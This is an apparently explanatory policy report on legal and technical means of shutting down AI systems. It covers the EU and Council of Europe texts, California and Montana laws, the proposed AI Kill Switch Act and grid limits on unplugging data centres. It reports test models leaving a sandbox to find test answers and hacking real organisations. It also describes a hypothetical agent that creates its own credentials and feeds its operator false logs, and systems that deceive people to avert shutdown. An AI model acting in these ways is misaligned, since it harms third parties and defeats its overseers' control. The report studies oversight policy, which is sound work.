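The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention only requires governments to assess whether a ban or moratorium is needed. A government could consider banning facial recognition in public places, decide against it and still comply fully. The clause also covers kinds of use rather than individual systems, so it would not apply to a single water company that can no longer control its software. If a government did impose a moratorium, national law would require institutions to stop, and the convention would have had the same effect as a power to order a stop. To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, including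 three from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification in May 2026 counts towards the five but not the three.

CAIDP promotes the convention, but the clause on moratoria mentions neither termination nor human control, so nothing in its wording suggests that it drew on the Universal Guidelines. The negotiations are harder to study than the drafting of the OMB memo because in early 2023 the governments moved the drafting of the convention to a group that excluded civil-society observers, who could still take part in the plenary meetings. OMB took written comments from anyone and published both the comments and its reply.

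### California and Montana

California came closer than any other American state to requiring an off switch for the most powerful AI. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a model that cost more than $100 million and used a very large amount of computing power. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, including modified versions.

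The phrase "under the developer's control" excluded copies that strangers had downloaded from published weights, so the developer would not have had to stop them. The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run such a model, which would have been a useful second way to stop it.

SB 1047 would mainly have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but it also contained the beginnings of a duty to carry one out. A developer would have had to describe in a safety protocol the conditions under which it would do so, and then follow the protocol. It could have named loss of control as one of those conditions. It would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

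Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to which systems it covered, not to the idea of an off switch. He said the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and might give the public a false sense of security.

A year later to the day, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It has no shutdown requirement, but the largest developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it or face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promises in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions, California can penalise it for breaking that promise. The law can make the voluntary commitments made at Seoul partly enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

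SB 53 is unusual because it explicitly covers loss of control. If a developer loses control of one of its most advanced models and this causes death or injury, the developer must report the incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

In April 2025 Montana passed the Right to Compute Act, meant mainly to protect people's freedom to own and use computers. The bill as introduced would also have required operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI, such as a power station or a waterworks, to be able to disable the AI and return the facility to human control. That would have been an excellent rule for our water company, because it required a working alternative to the AI as well as a way to switch it off.

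The legislature replaced it with a much weaker requirement that operators write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, such as NIST's framework. Operators of infrastructure in Montana who choose NIST's framework must therefore consider its provisions on deactivation, but they don't have to follow them.

### The texts compared

The table lists the rules by date. "Duty to stop" and "duty to be able to stop" describe the content of each rule, whether or not anyone can enforce it.

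| Text | Who must act | Trigger | Required act | Force and status | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | States and public authorities | Use would violate human rights obligations | Prohibit the use | Soft law | Limited duty to stop |
| NIST framework (2023) | Organisations that choose to follow it | Results inconsistent with intended use, or unacceptable risk | Have and apply means of deactivation; cease until the risk is manageable | Voluntary; under revision | Duty to be able to stop, and duty to stop |
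| M-24-10 (March 2024) | US federal agencies, with exceptions for national security | Minimum practices not met, or risk too high | Stop using the AI | Bound agencies until April 2025 | Duty to stop |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | AI companies that signed | Risk above the company's own threshold | Do not develop or deploy | Voluntary | Promise to stop |
| EU AI Act (June 2024) | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI; regulators | System breaks the rules or presents a risk | Provide a means of stopping; correct, withdraw, disable or recall; suspend use | Law; these duties due from December 2027 or August 2028 | All three kinds |
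| Council of Europe convention (September 2024) | States that ratify | Uses the state considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Assess the need for a moratorium or ban | Treaty; binds only states that ratify | None directly |
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Developers of the largest models; computing providers | Start of training, for the means of shutdown; the developer's own conditions, for its use | Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Vetoed in September 2024 | Mainly a duty to be able to stop |
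| M-25-21 (April 2025) | US federal agencies, with exceptions for national security | Minimum practices not met | Cease using the AI until it complies | Binding on agencies; replaced M-24-10 | Duty to stop |
| Right to Compute Act, Montana (April 2025) | Operators of critical infrastructure that AI controls | Use of AI to control the facility | Write a risk management policy | State law | None directly |
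| SB 53, California (September 2025) | Developers of the most advanced models | Loss of control that causes death or injury, among other incidents | Report to the state | State law since January 2026 | None; a duty to report |

The two OMB memos come closest to the termination obligation. They require an agency to stop using a system without waiting for a regulator, even if the agency is still looking for a fix. M-24-10 was the clearer of the two about risk that an agency cannot reduce. The memos differ from the coalition's rule mainly in that they bind one government's agencies and no private companies, and they let an agency resume using the system once the agency complies.

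Article 26 of the EU's AI Act comes almost as close to the Guidelines' termination duty. It will cover far more institutions, including private ones, and is enforceable by fines. But it requires them to suspend a system rather than end it permanently, and it did not yet apply at the end of 2026.

Legislators have good reasons to use risk or non-compliance, rather than loss of control, as the trigger for shutdown. Checking an institution's precautions is easier than establishing when it lost control, as the Knight Capital case showed. A trigger based on risk also covers a biased benefits system that remains under human control.

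The disadvantage of basing the duty on risk is that an agency can decide that a risk is acceptable, or that the benefits outweigh it, and the people who make that decision often want to keep the system. The termination obligation does not allow this weighing once humans have lost control. A law could combine the two, with a general duty to stop a system when its risks are too high and a stricter rule for systems that the people responsible can no longer control.

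If a model escaped its developer's control and killed someone, California's SB 53 would require the developer to report the incident to the state within 15 days, but the law itself would not require the developer to switch the model off.

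## Escaped AI agents and kill-switch proposals, 2026

Two events in the summer of 2026 made shutting down AI systems an urgent subject in Congress. In June the US government made Anthropic, the developer of Claude, withdraw two models it still controlled. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into another company's systems. By autumn, members of Congress, the governor of California and members of both houses of the British Parliament had called for some form of kill switch.

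### The June shutdown

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours because, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

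Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the department had most likely relied on export regulations. These let the department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members had doubts too.

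The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as narrow and the software flaws it exposed as minor, already known, and of a kind that other public models could also find. Anthropic also said that the department's letter gave no details of its concern.

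The department lifted the controls at the end of June, after 18 days by Rasser's (2026) count in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

The termination obligation would not have applied to either model, since Anthropic still had control, as it showed by switching both off. The government had instead ordered a stop under rules not written for that purpose. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set proper standards and a defined process. Anthropic also thought the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as a statute made the process transparent, fair and clear.

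### The July escape

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models left the test environment, which OpenAI had meant to be isolated, and looked for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

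The termination obligation applies when human control of a system is "no longer possible", and it is debatable whether that was the case here. OpenAI had not told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they were acting where it had never meant them to act, but it could still switch them off. On a strict reading, the duty therefore never arose, though it probably did if only normal means of control count.

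OpenAI's response was close to what the coalition had in mind. By 28 July, without waiting for a government order, it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. In effect, OpenAI withdrew the model from service but kept a copy. But the model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, so the company lost no sales by deactivating it. In its update, OpenAI announced no such step for GPT-5.6 Sol.

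There is also some doubt about when OpenAI knew. The company wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) later reported that OpenAI staff did not realise the models had broken out for a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Both accounts could be true if the security team noticed the activity but did not realise how far it had gone.

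An institution can't act on a loss of control it hasn't noticed, which is a serious problem for any duty that begins when control is lost. Employees at Knight Capital at least received 97 e-mails that could have alerted them, though they ignored them. The guidelines do not explicitly require an institution to watch for signs that it is losing control, and a statute based on them would need to add that requirement.

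### What other companies found

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, about one per 47,000 runs, in which a model had reached the internet and got into a real organisation's systems. The earliest incident dated from April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to Chan (2026) in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

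These cases differed from OpenAI's in that Anthropic found no indication that its models were trying to cheat on the test, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). A contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. Meta disclosed a similar case, also involving Irregular, in which a model instructed to hack a fictitious company attacked a real one with the same name.

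On 4 August OpenAI reported another case of mistaken identity in a test by Irregular. The same day, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours, which makes the total less alarming. They had deliberately given the models internet access and had not told them to avoid using it.

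Google had three incidents in May and knew about them by July, but it disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. The software developer Simon Willison quoted a report saying Google had not thought the incidents worth announcing. Google said its model had stopped each time it identified the systems as a real company's.

In several of these cases, a model roughly followed its instructions but people had connected it to the wrong network, so it would be an exaggeration to call them all escapes. Evaluating the test better beforehand, in line with the guidelines' fifth principle, would have helped more than a duty to terminate the model afterwards. The cases also show how hard it can be to identify the responsible institution. The developer supplied the model and the contractor ran the test, so each could argue that the other had "established" the system.

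Frazier cited a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require the ability to stop AI systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them stopped.

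To come under the bill, a company must meet three conditions:

- It operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It makes the system available to others, for example as an online service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

A covered system is one whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current US cloud prices, regardless of what the developer paid. A company must meet both financial tests.

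| Company | Computing cost of the system | Yearly revenue from it | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer that sells access to its own model | $300 million | $2 billion | Yes |
| A start-up that sells access to its own model | $300 million | $200 million | No, too little revenue |
| A firm with a cheap but very popular chatbot | $40 million | $2 billion | No, too little computing power |
| A firm that sells an online legal service built on someone else's model | $300 million | $600 million | Yes |
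| A water company that uses a model only to run its own pumps | $300 million | None | No, it doesn't offer the system to others |

The Secretary would have to update the definitions, including these thresholds, by rule within 90 days and then every year, taking into account the burden on small businesses, the system's importance for national security and how its developer makes the weights available. The bill exempts those who operate or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

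H.R. 9917 would cover only a few large companies. That is a sensible start if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, but the bill would not cover most of the systems that worried the coalition in 2018, such as software that scores benefit claims.

### What counts as loss of control

The U.S. House of Representatives text on Lieu's website defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It gives four examples:

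- The system disobeys instructions where critical infrastructure or something else of great importance is at stake.
- It changes its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission.
- It subverts a mechanism for monitoring it or shutting it down.
- It gains access to its own weights without permission.

The Secretary's power to give orders depends on a "covered incident", which can be any of four things: a loss-of-control scenario; interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down; concealment of the system's capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.

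H.R. 9917's definition of loss of control is much broader than the condition in the termination obligation. In the city pumps example, the coalition's duty begins on Friday, when the software rejects every command. A loss-of-control scenario under the bill could begin on Monday, with the first rejected commands, if the software was large enough to be covered.

However, the word "goal" could make the definition hard to apply. Software that rejects commands because of a faulty sensor has no unintended goal in any ordinary sense. A company could insist on finding out why its software misbehaves before admitting that the definition applies. The coalition's test applies later but is simpler, because an engineer can see that nobody controls the pumps before finding out why.

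### Powers and penalties

H.R. 9917 would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would have to consider a graduated approach that starts with slowing a system down or disabling one of its functions, and could include moving the people who depend on it to a backup. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of these steps disrupting critical infrastructure.

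If the Secretary determined that a covered incident had occurred, the government could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Investigators could use the preserved weights to study the system, and the government would have to verify compliance.

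The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. This procedure is faster and clearer than the one Anthropic had in June, although the Secretary would be reviewing their own order.

A company that broke the rules could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, which include the duty to obey a shutdown order. For a company that just reached the revenue threshold, 25 days of the maximum fine would equal a year's revenue from the system. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from the system would take in more each day than the maximum daily fine. The bill also lets the government take a company to court,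 which might worry the largest companies more.

### Would it have applied in June or July?

Reps. Lieu and Moran said their bill addressed the problems caused by the OpenAI and Anthropic episodes (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The text supports this only in part.

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so the Secretary might have had no power to act. The government could argue that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and that the models had left one. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" has no such condition. The unreleased model raises a further difficulty because OpenAI had not made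 it available to anyone else.

The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which probably explains the mismatch. The exclusion has a good purpose, because companies would test less if every alarming result could bring a shutdown order. Congress could keep that protection for testing while limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

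The June episode doesn't fit well either. The government was worried that people might misuse Fable 5, and neither side's account describes a covered incident, which must happen before the Secretary can give an emergency order. H.R. 9917 also doesn't restrict the Commerce Department's use of export law, so the government could still do what it did in June.

### Other American proposals

Lieu has since won the post of House Democratic caucus chair. In late November he wanted Congress to pass shutdown powers in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass by early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Other proposals in Congress include S. 5417 in the Senate and a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean Jr.

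Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill he unveiled on 23 September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A ban avoids having to decide when control has been lost, because nobody may build the system. But someone would still have to decide what counts as superintelligence, and a less capable system can also get out of control.

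California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that calls for an expert panel to develop new safety measures. Chen (2026) reported in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* that a kill switch was among his aims. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required one. The order moves California back towards the idea, but developers would not have to follow the panel's advice unless it gained the force of law.

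### The British proposals

Members of both houses of the British Parliament tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones called such powers a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. In the Commons, *Alex Sobel's amendment* would have allowed regulations to give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or AI systems running in it, in an AI security or operational emergency.

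Shutting down a data centre to stop an AI system would also shut down everything else running there, which might include a hospital's records system. The option to shut down only the AI systems is therefore valuable, provided somebody can identify them in time.

The British government rejected the idea in September. *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'* (Hale, 2026) sums up the reasoning, which was that a British kill switch would not stop dangerous AI from the United States. That is a fair argument against relying on a national switch to prevent superintelligence. It is less convincing against a switch for ordinary emergencies, because a minister might still need to stop a system that was running in a British data centre and disrupting the country's water supply.

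Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government also refused to back Sobel's separate bill against superintelligence but was exploring narrower measures on national security.

### The case against a government kill switch

Frazier complains that nobody has settled who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when. H.R. 9917 addresses the first two questions reasonably well by naming the Secretary of Homeland Security and listing the possible measures, but it is weaker on timing. An official would have to decide that a system had an unintended goal, perhaps within hours and using data that only the company holds. The company would have up to 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it, which is a long time in an emergency.

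Other critics distrust the government more than the technology. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, commented on the June controls that every AI model will have flaws that need fixing. It asked whether the government could now shut down an American developer whenever someone found one. H.R. 9917 partly addresses this concern because ordinary software flaws are not covered incidents. But the Secretary can rewrite some definitions every year, and a broad reading of "unintended goal" could cover much normal misbehaviour.

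A shutdown can also harm the wrong people. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on relations with Europe, the June order hurt the cyber defenders who had been using Anthropic's models. It also angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Rasser drew a milder conclusion and asked for remedies between doing nothing and shutting a model down. His article appeared the day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, which includes graduated measures of this kind.

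The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) made the most sweeping objection, that a compulsory switch would itself cause a disaster. One danger is that hackers could use the switch to turn off a service that millions of people depend on. Companies would have to guard it well, and the bill contains little detail on how. Still, few people would want to run a refinery or chemical plant without an emergency shutdown system, and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) noted that such plants have used these systems for years.

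Supporters argue that a switch would help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compared it to the brakes that allow a car to go fast. Lieu's office also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though the result offers little guidance on who should decide to use it.

### Whose duty is it to stop?

None of these measures clearly requires a company to terminate a system on its own initiative when it loses control.

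| Measure | Who decides to stop | Condition | Kind of rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Guidelines, principle twelve | The institution | Human control is no longer possible | Duty to stop | Civil-society text |
| June export controls | Commerce Department | National security concern about foreign access | In effect, a power to order a stop | Lifted |
| H.R. 9917 | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Duty to be able to stop, and power to order a stop | Before Congress |
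| Sanders bill | Congress, in advance | The system is a superintelligence | Ban | Before Congress |
| Newsom's order | Left open | Left open | None yet | Expert panel to develop measures |
| Sobel's amendment | A British minister | AI security or operational emergency | Power to order a stop | Refused by the government |

H.R. 9917 comes closest to requiring termination. If a covered developer discovers that its model has disabled a shutdown mechanism, the developer must have another way to shut the model down and must report the incident within 15 days. But it may leave the model running until the Secretary orders otherwise. The Secretary must consider a graduated framework that "applies when there is evidence of a credible risk", so a strict regulator might narrow this gap by requiring companies to use their shutdown mechanisms as well as maintain them. The bill doesn't require such a rule.

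Congress could add the missing duty in one sentence, requiring a company to suspend a system as soon as the company learns of certain incidents and to keep it suspended until the Secretary has reviewed the case. Interference with an instruction to shut down would be a better trigger than the bill's full definition of loss of control, which is so broad that a company might have to withdraw a popular product over one odd episode. Such interference is close to the coalition's idea of lost control, and a company can usually tell whether it has happened.

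Lieu and Moran also do not cite the Universal Guidelines in the bill or in their announcement. Moran said that "humans keep the capability to control the technology we build" when people take stewardship seriously. The coalition expressed a similar wish in 2018, that people retain control over the systems they create, but the idea is too common to be evidence of influence. The sponsors say they were responding to the summer's events, which is a more convincing explanation.

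### Civil society and the courts

The groups that Lieu's office lists as supporters work mainly on AI policy and the dangers of advanced AI. Neither EPIC nor CAIDP is among them, although CAIDP had recommended a termination obligation to governments as recently as 2025. The lead on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, another group that did not sign the guidelines, also backed the bill.

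The British campaign had a similar ally in ControlAI, which also supports H.R. 9917. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group worked with Sobel to propose his clause and that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. The proposal's definition of superintelligence refers to systems that can "escape human oversight". Loss of control was a minor theme for the privacy campaigners of 2018 but is the main one for these newer groups.

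On 12 November, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

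CAIDP's 2023 complaint about GPT-4 could succeed only if the Federal Trade Commission acted on it. The new plaintiffs can put their case directly to a judge, but they are also asking for much more. If the plaintiffs won, the companies would have to stop work on future models even if they had never lost control of one.

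## Whether a system out of control can be shut down

An institution bound by the termination obligation would need a practical way to stop its system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explained that companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest AI systems run across many computers at once and have no single off switch. The institution's options depend on where the system is running and who controls those computers.

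### Levels of intervention

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe several levels at which somebody could interrupt an AI system, from the chips it runs on to the networks it uses. Each level has at least one "intervention owner" with the technical means to act, which may not be the company that developed the system.

The steps at each level can be narrow or broad. The table shows this for the earlier example of the city pumps, with the software running in a data centre shared with other organisations.

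| Level | Narrow step | Broad step | Who can take it | Who else the broad step could hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Cancel the software's password for the pumps | Close the service to every customer | Water company for its own pumps; software firm for the service | The firm's other customers |
| Model | Stop the copy that runs the pumps | Stop every copy | Software firm | The firm's other customers |
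| Chips | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect every chip running the model | Data centre operator | Anyone sharing those chips |
| Data centre | Shut down one group of servers | Shut down the whole site | Data centre operator | Every other tenant, perhaps including a hospital |
| Networks | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses | Network companies | Unrelated websites and services |

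Broader steps do more damage to bystanders, so the best choice is usually the narrowest one that works. But a narrow step requires more information. The software firm can stop just the misbehaving copy if it knows which one it is, but otherwise it may have to stop them all.

The right step also depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can restrict access or block the criminal's internet address. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) has left a closed environment without its operator noticing, several organisations may have to take broader measures together.

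Feldgoise and colleagues list what an official should know before ordering a shutdown: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. An institution with a duty to terminate needs the same information. It can't know the source of an incident in advance, but it can keep an up-to-date list of telephone numbers for the people who control each measure.

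### A model on its developer's servers

Suppose the software firm runs the pump model only on its own servers, and forty water companies use it over the internet. At 9:00 on a Friday, the model starts rejecting every command from every operator.

The water companies can act first by cancelling the passwords the model uses to operate their pumps. This takes a few minutes and needs nobody's permission. The pumps may then stay at their last settings, so each company needs someone ready to take over the controls.

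The firm can order its servers to stop running the model. If that fails, staff can switch off the machines. They can then check every server and keep a secure copy of the model for investigators. A prepared firm might finish all this within an hour.

Passwords that operators don't know about are a possible weak point. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) note in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University, that AI agents have already acquired and used accounts and credentials unknown to their operators. In the pump example this would be manageable, because once the firm has stopped every copy, no model is left to use the hidden passwords. Someone should still find and cancel them before a replacement goes into service.

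Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026. This shows that a developer can act quickly when it controls the servers, although Anthropic had not lost control of either model.

### Cutting off the electricity

Colgan and colleagues concluded that if a developer can't or won't stop a system, American authorities could not cut the power to its data centre both quickly and legally.

They placed the measure last on a ladder of six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly:

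1. The developer or the company using the system detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system from the network and cancels its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre operator shuts down the facility.
5. The authorities compel network companies to disconnect it.
6. The utility, grid operator or government cuts off the electricity.

The authorities would reach the sixth step only if the earlier ones failed. The developer might be unable to act, or unwilling to for commercial or legal reasons. The AI system might have turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it. People might also take too long to agree that they had lost control, which is a problem for the termination obligation too. A capable system could cause these failures deliberately, for example by deceiving the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

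Colgan and colleagues think the case for cutting power is strongest when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that the authorities can identify. If a system threatened civilisation, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

In one example, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no means of stopping the agent.

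Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins to extract payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. The firm notices nothing because the agent gives it false logs.

The scenario is useful because the developer has already lost the ability to shut down every copy of the model, even though nobody has published its weights. Under the termination obligation, the firm most clearly bears the duty, since it put the agent into service. But it doesn't know it has lost control. If it found out and still refused to act, the courts would be the most realistic way to force a shutdown.

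Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. These include difficulty locating the agent, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Locating the agent is a particular problem because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A model trained in one enormous data centre may therefore be able to run in many smaller ones, which are harder to find.

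The rules for the power grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people far away, according to *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), Heatmap News' account of the paper. The authorities might eventually get a court order, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere.

### What happened when data centres lost the grid

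Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, lists three such events in the area served by the Virginia utility Dominion, in July 2024, February 2025 and July 2026. The first and last show how a data centre can keep running without grid power.

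At about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, equipment on a high-voltage line failed. The line's automatic controls tried several times to restore it, which caused six brief drops in voltage within 82 seconds. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched to their own supplies. According to the *Incident Review* by NERC, the organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, the data centres' own protection systems had disconnected them, not the utility's equipment.

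When the grid voltage drops, batteries or a spinning flywheel immediately power the computers until a diesel generator starts. Some data centres also count the disturbances. After three within a minute, for example, the site switches to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. This counting caused most of the lasting loss of demand in 2024, when about 1,260 megawatts did not return to the grid for hours.

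The event on 22 July 2026 was much larger. A mechanical failure put a line out of service at 7:56 a.m., and data centres using 2,970 megawatts began to leave the grid. This pushed up the voltage, which caused a second group to leave. In all, about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup supplies, making it the largest such event PJM has had.

An AI system in one of these buildings could have kept running throughout. The authorities could eventually stop it by also blocking fuel deliveries to the generators, but this would be a slow way to deal with an emergency.

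These events also show that cutting off many data centres at once could affect other electricity users. In 2026 PJM had to reduce generation quickly to balance supply and demand. It did so within nine minutes and the grid suffered no significant harm, but a government cutting power to several large sites at once would need to warn the grid operator.

Regulators want data centres to stay connected to the grid during minor faults, and Savalia (2026) expects compulsory rules soon in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. Such rules would protect the grid, but data centres would still have generators that could keep them running despite a shutdown order.

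The federal government already has a quick way to move data centres off the grid when electricity is short. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in July that the Energy Department had issued emergency authorisations to PJM six times since May, and had just allowed another grid operator to make data centres use their backup generators. These orders are meant to reduce demand on the grid, and the computers can keep running on the generators, so an order to stop an AI system would have to cover the generators too.

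Some data centres may hardly depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reported on 12 projects that plan to use on-site power as their main supply, with a combined announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. Several such projects face delays and may never reach their announced size, but if they do, a utility could do little to shut them down by cutting off grid power.

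### Deciding to stop and carrying it out

Colgan and colleagues conclude that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. This is a fair criticism of a proposal that only gives a minister the power to order a shutdown, but it is less fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would also require the companies it covers to keep several technical means of shutdown.

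Even that bill would do little in the Brown scenario. The mid-sized firm would probably fall below the bill's revenue threshold. A large developer might be covered, but it could not switch off a copy it did not control. The data centre operator could stop the agent, but merely renting out the space would not give it a duty under the bill.

Other proposals focus more on how to control or stop a system. According to McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in Congress on 15 September, would have the US standards agency NIST develop standards and best practices for controlling AI agents. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, reported that experts were considering what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide to use it. Standards would help a company that was willing to stop its system, but they would not give a utility or a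 data centre the legal authority to act if the company refused.

### When others have downloaded the weights

In the second, harder version of the pump example, the software firm published the model's weights a year earlier, and 2,000 organisations and individuals downloaded them. Some of the water companies now run their own copies. On Friday morning, the same fault causes every copy to start rejecting commands.

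| Step | Only on the developer's servers | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The firm can monitor every copy | The firm can monitor only its own copies |
| Cancel passwords | The firm and its customers can cancel the ones they know about | Each user has to cancel its own |
| Stop the model | The firm can stop every copy | The firm can stop only its own copies |
| Shut down the servers | The firm can switch them off | Each operator has to act, and some are unknown |
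| Disconnect the network | Usually unnecessary | Many network companies have to act, and one missed connection may be enough to keep a copy online |
| Cut off the electricity | Usually unnecessary | The authorities have to find every site, including those abroad or with backup power |

From the third step on, the developer can no longer terminate the system as a whole. It can still terminate the copies on its own servers and remove the weights from its website, but this only prevents new downloads from that site. It can also warn the people who already have the weights, if it knows who they are.

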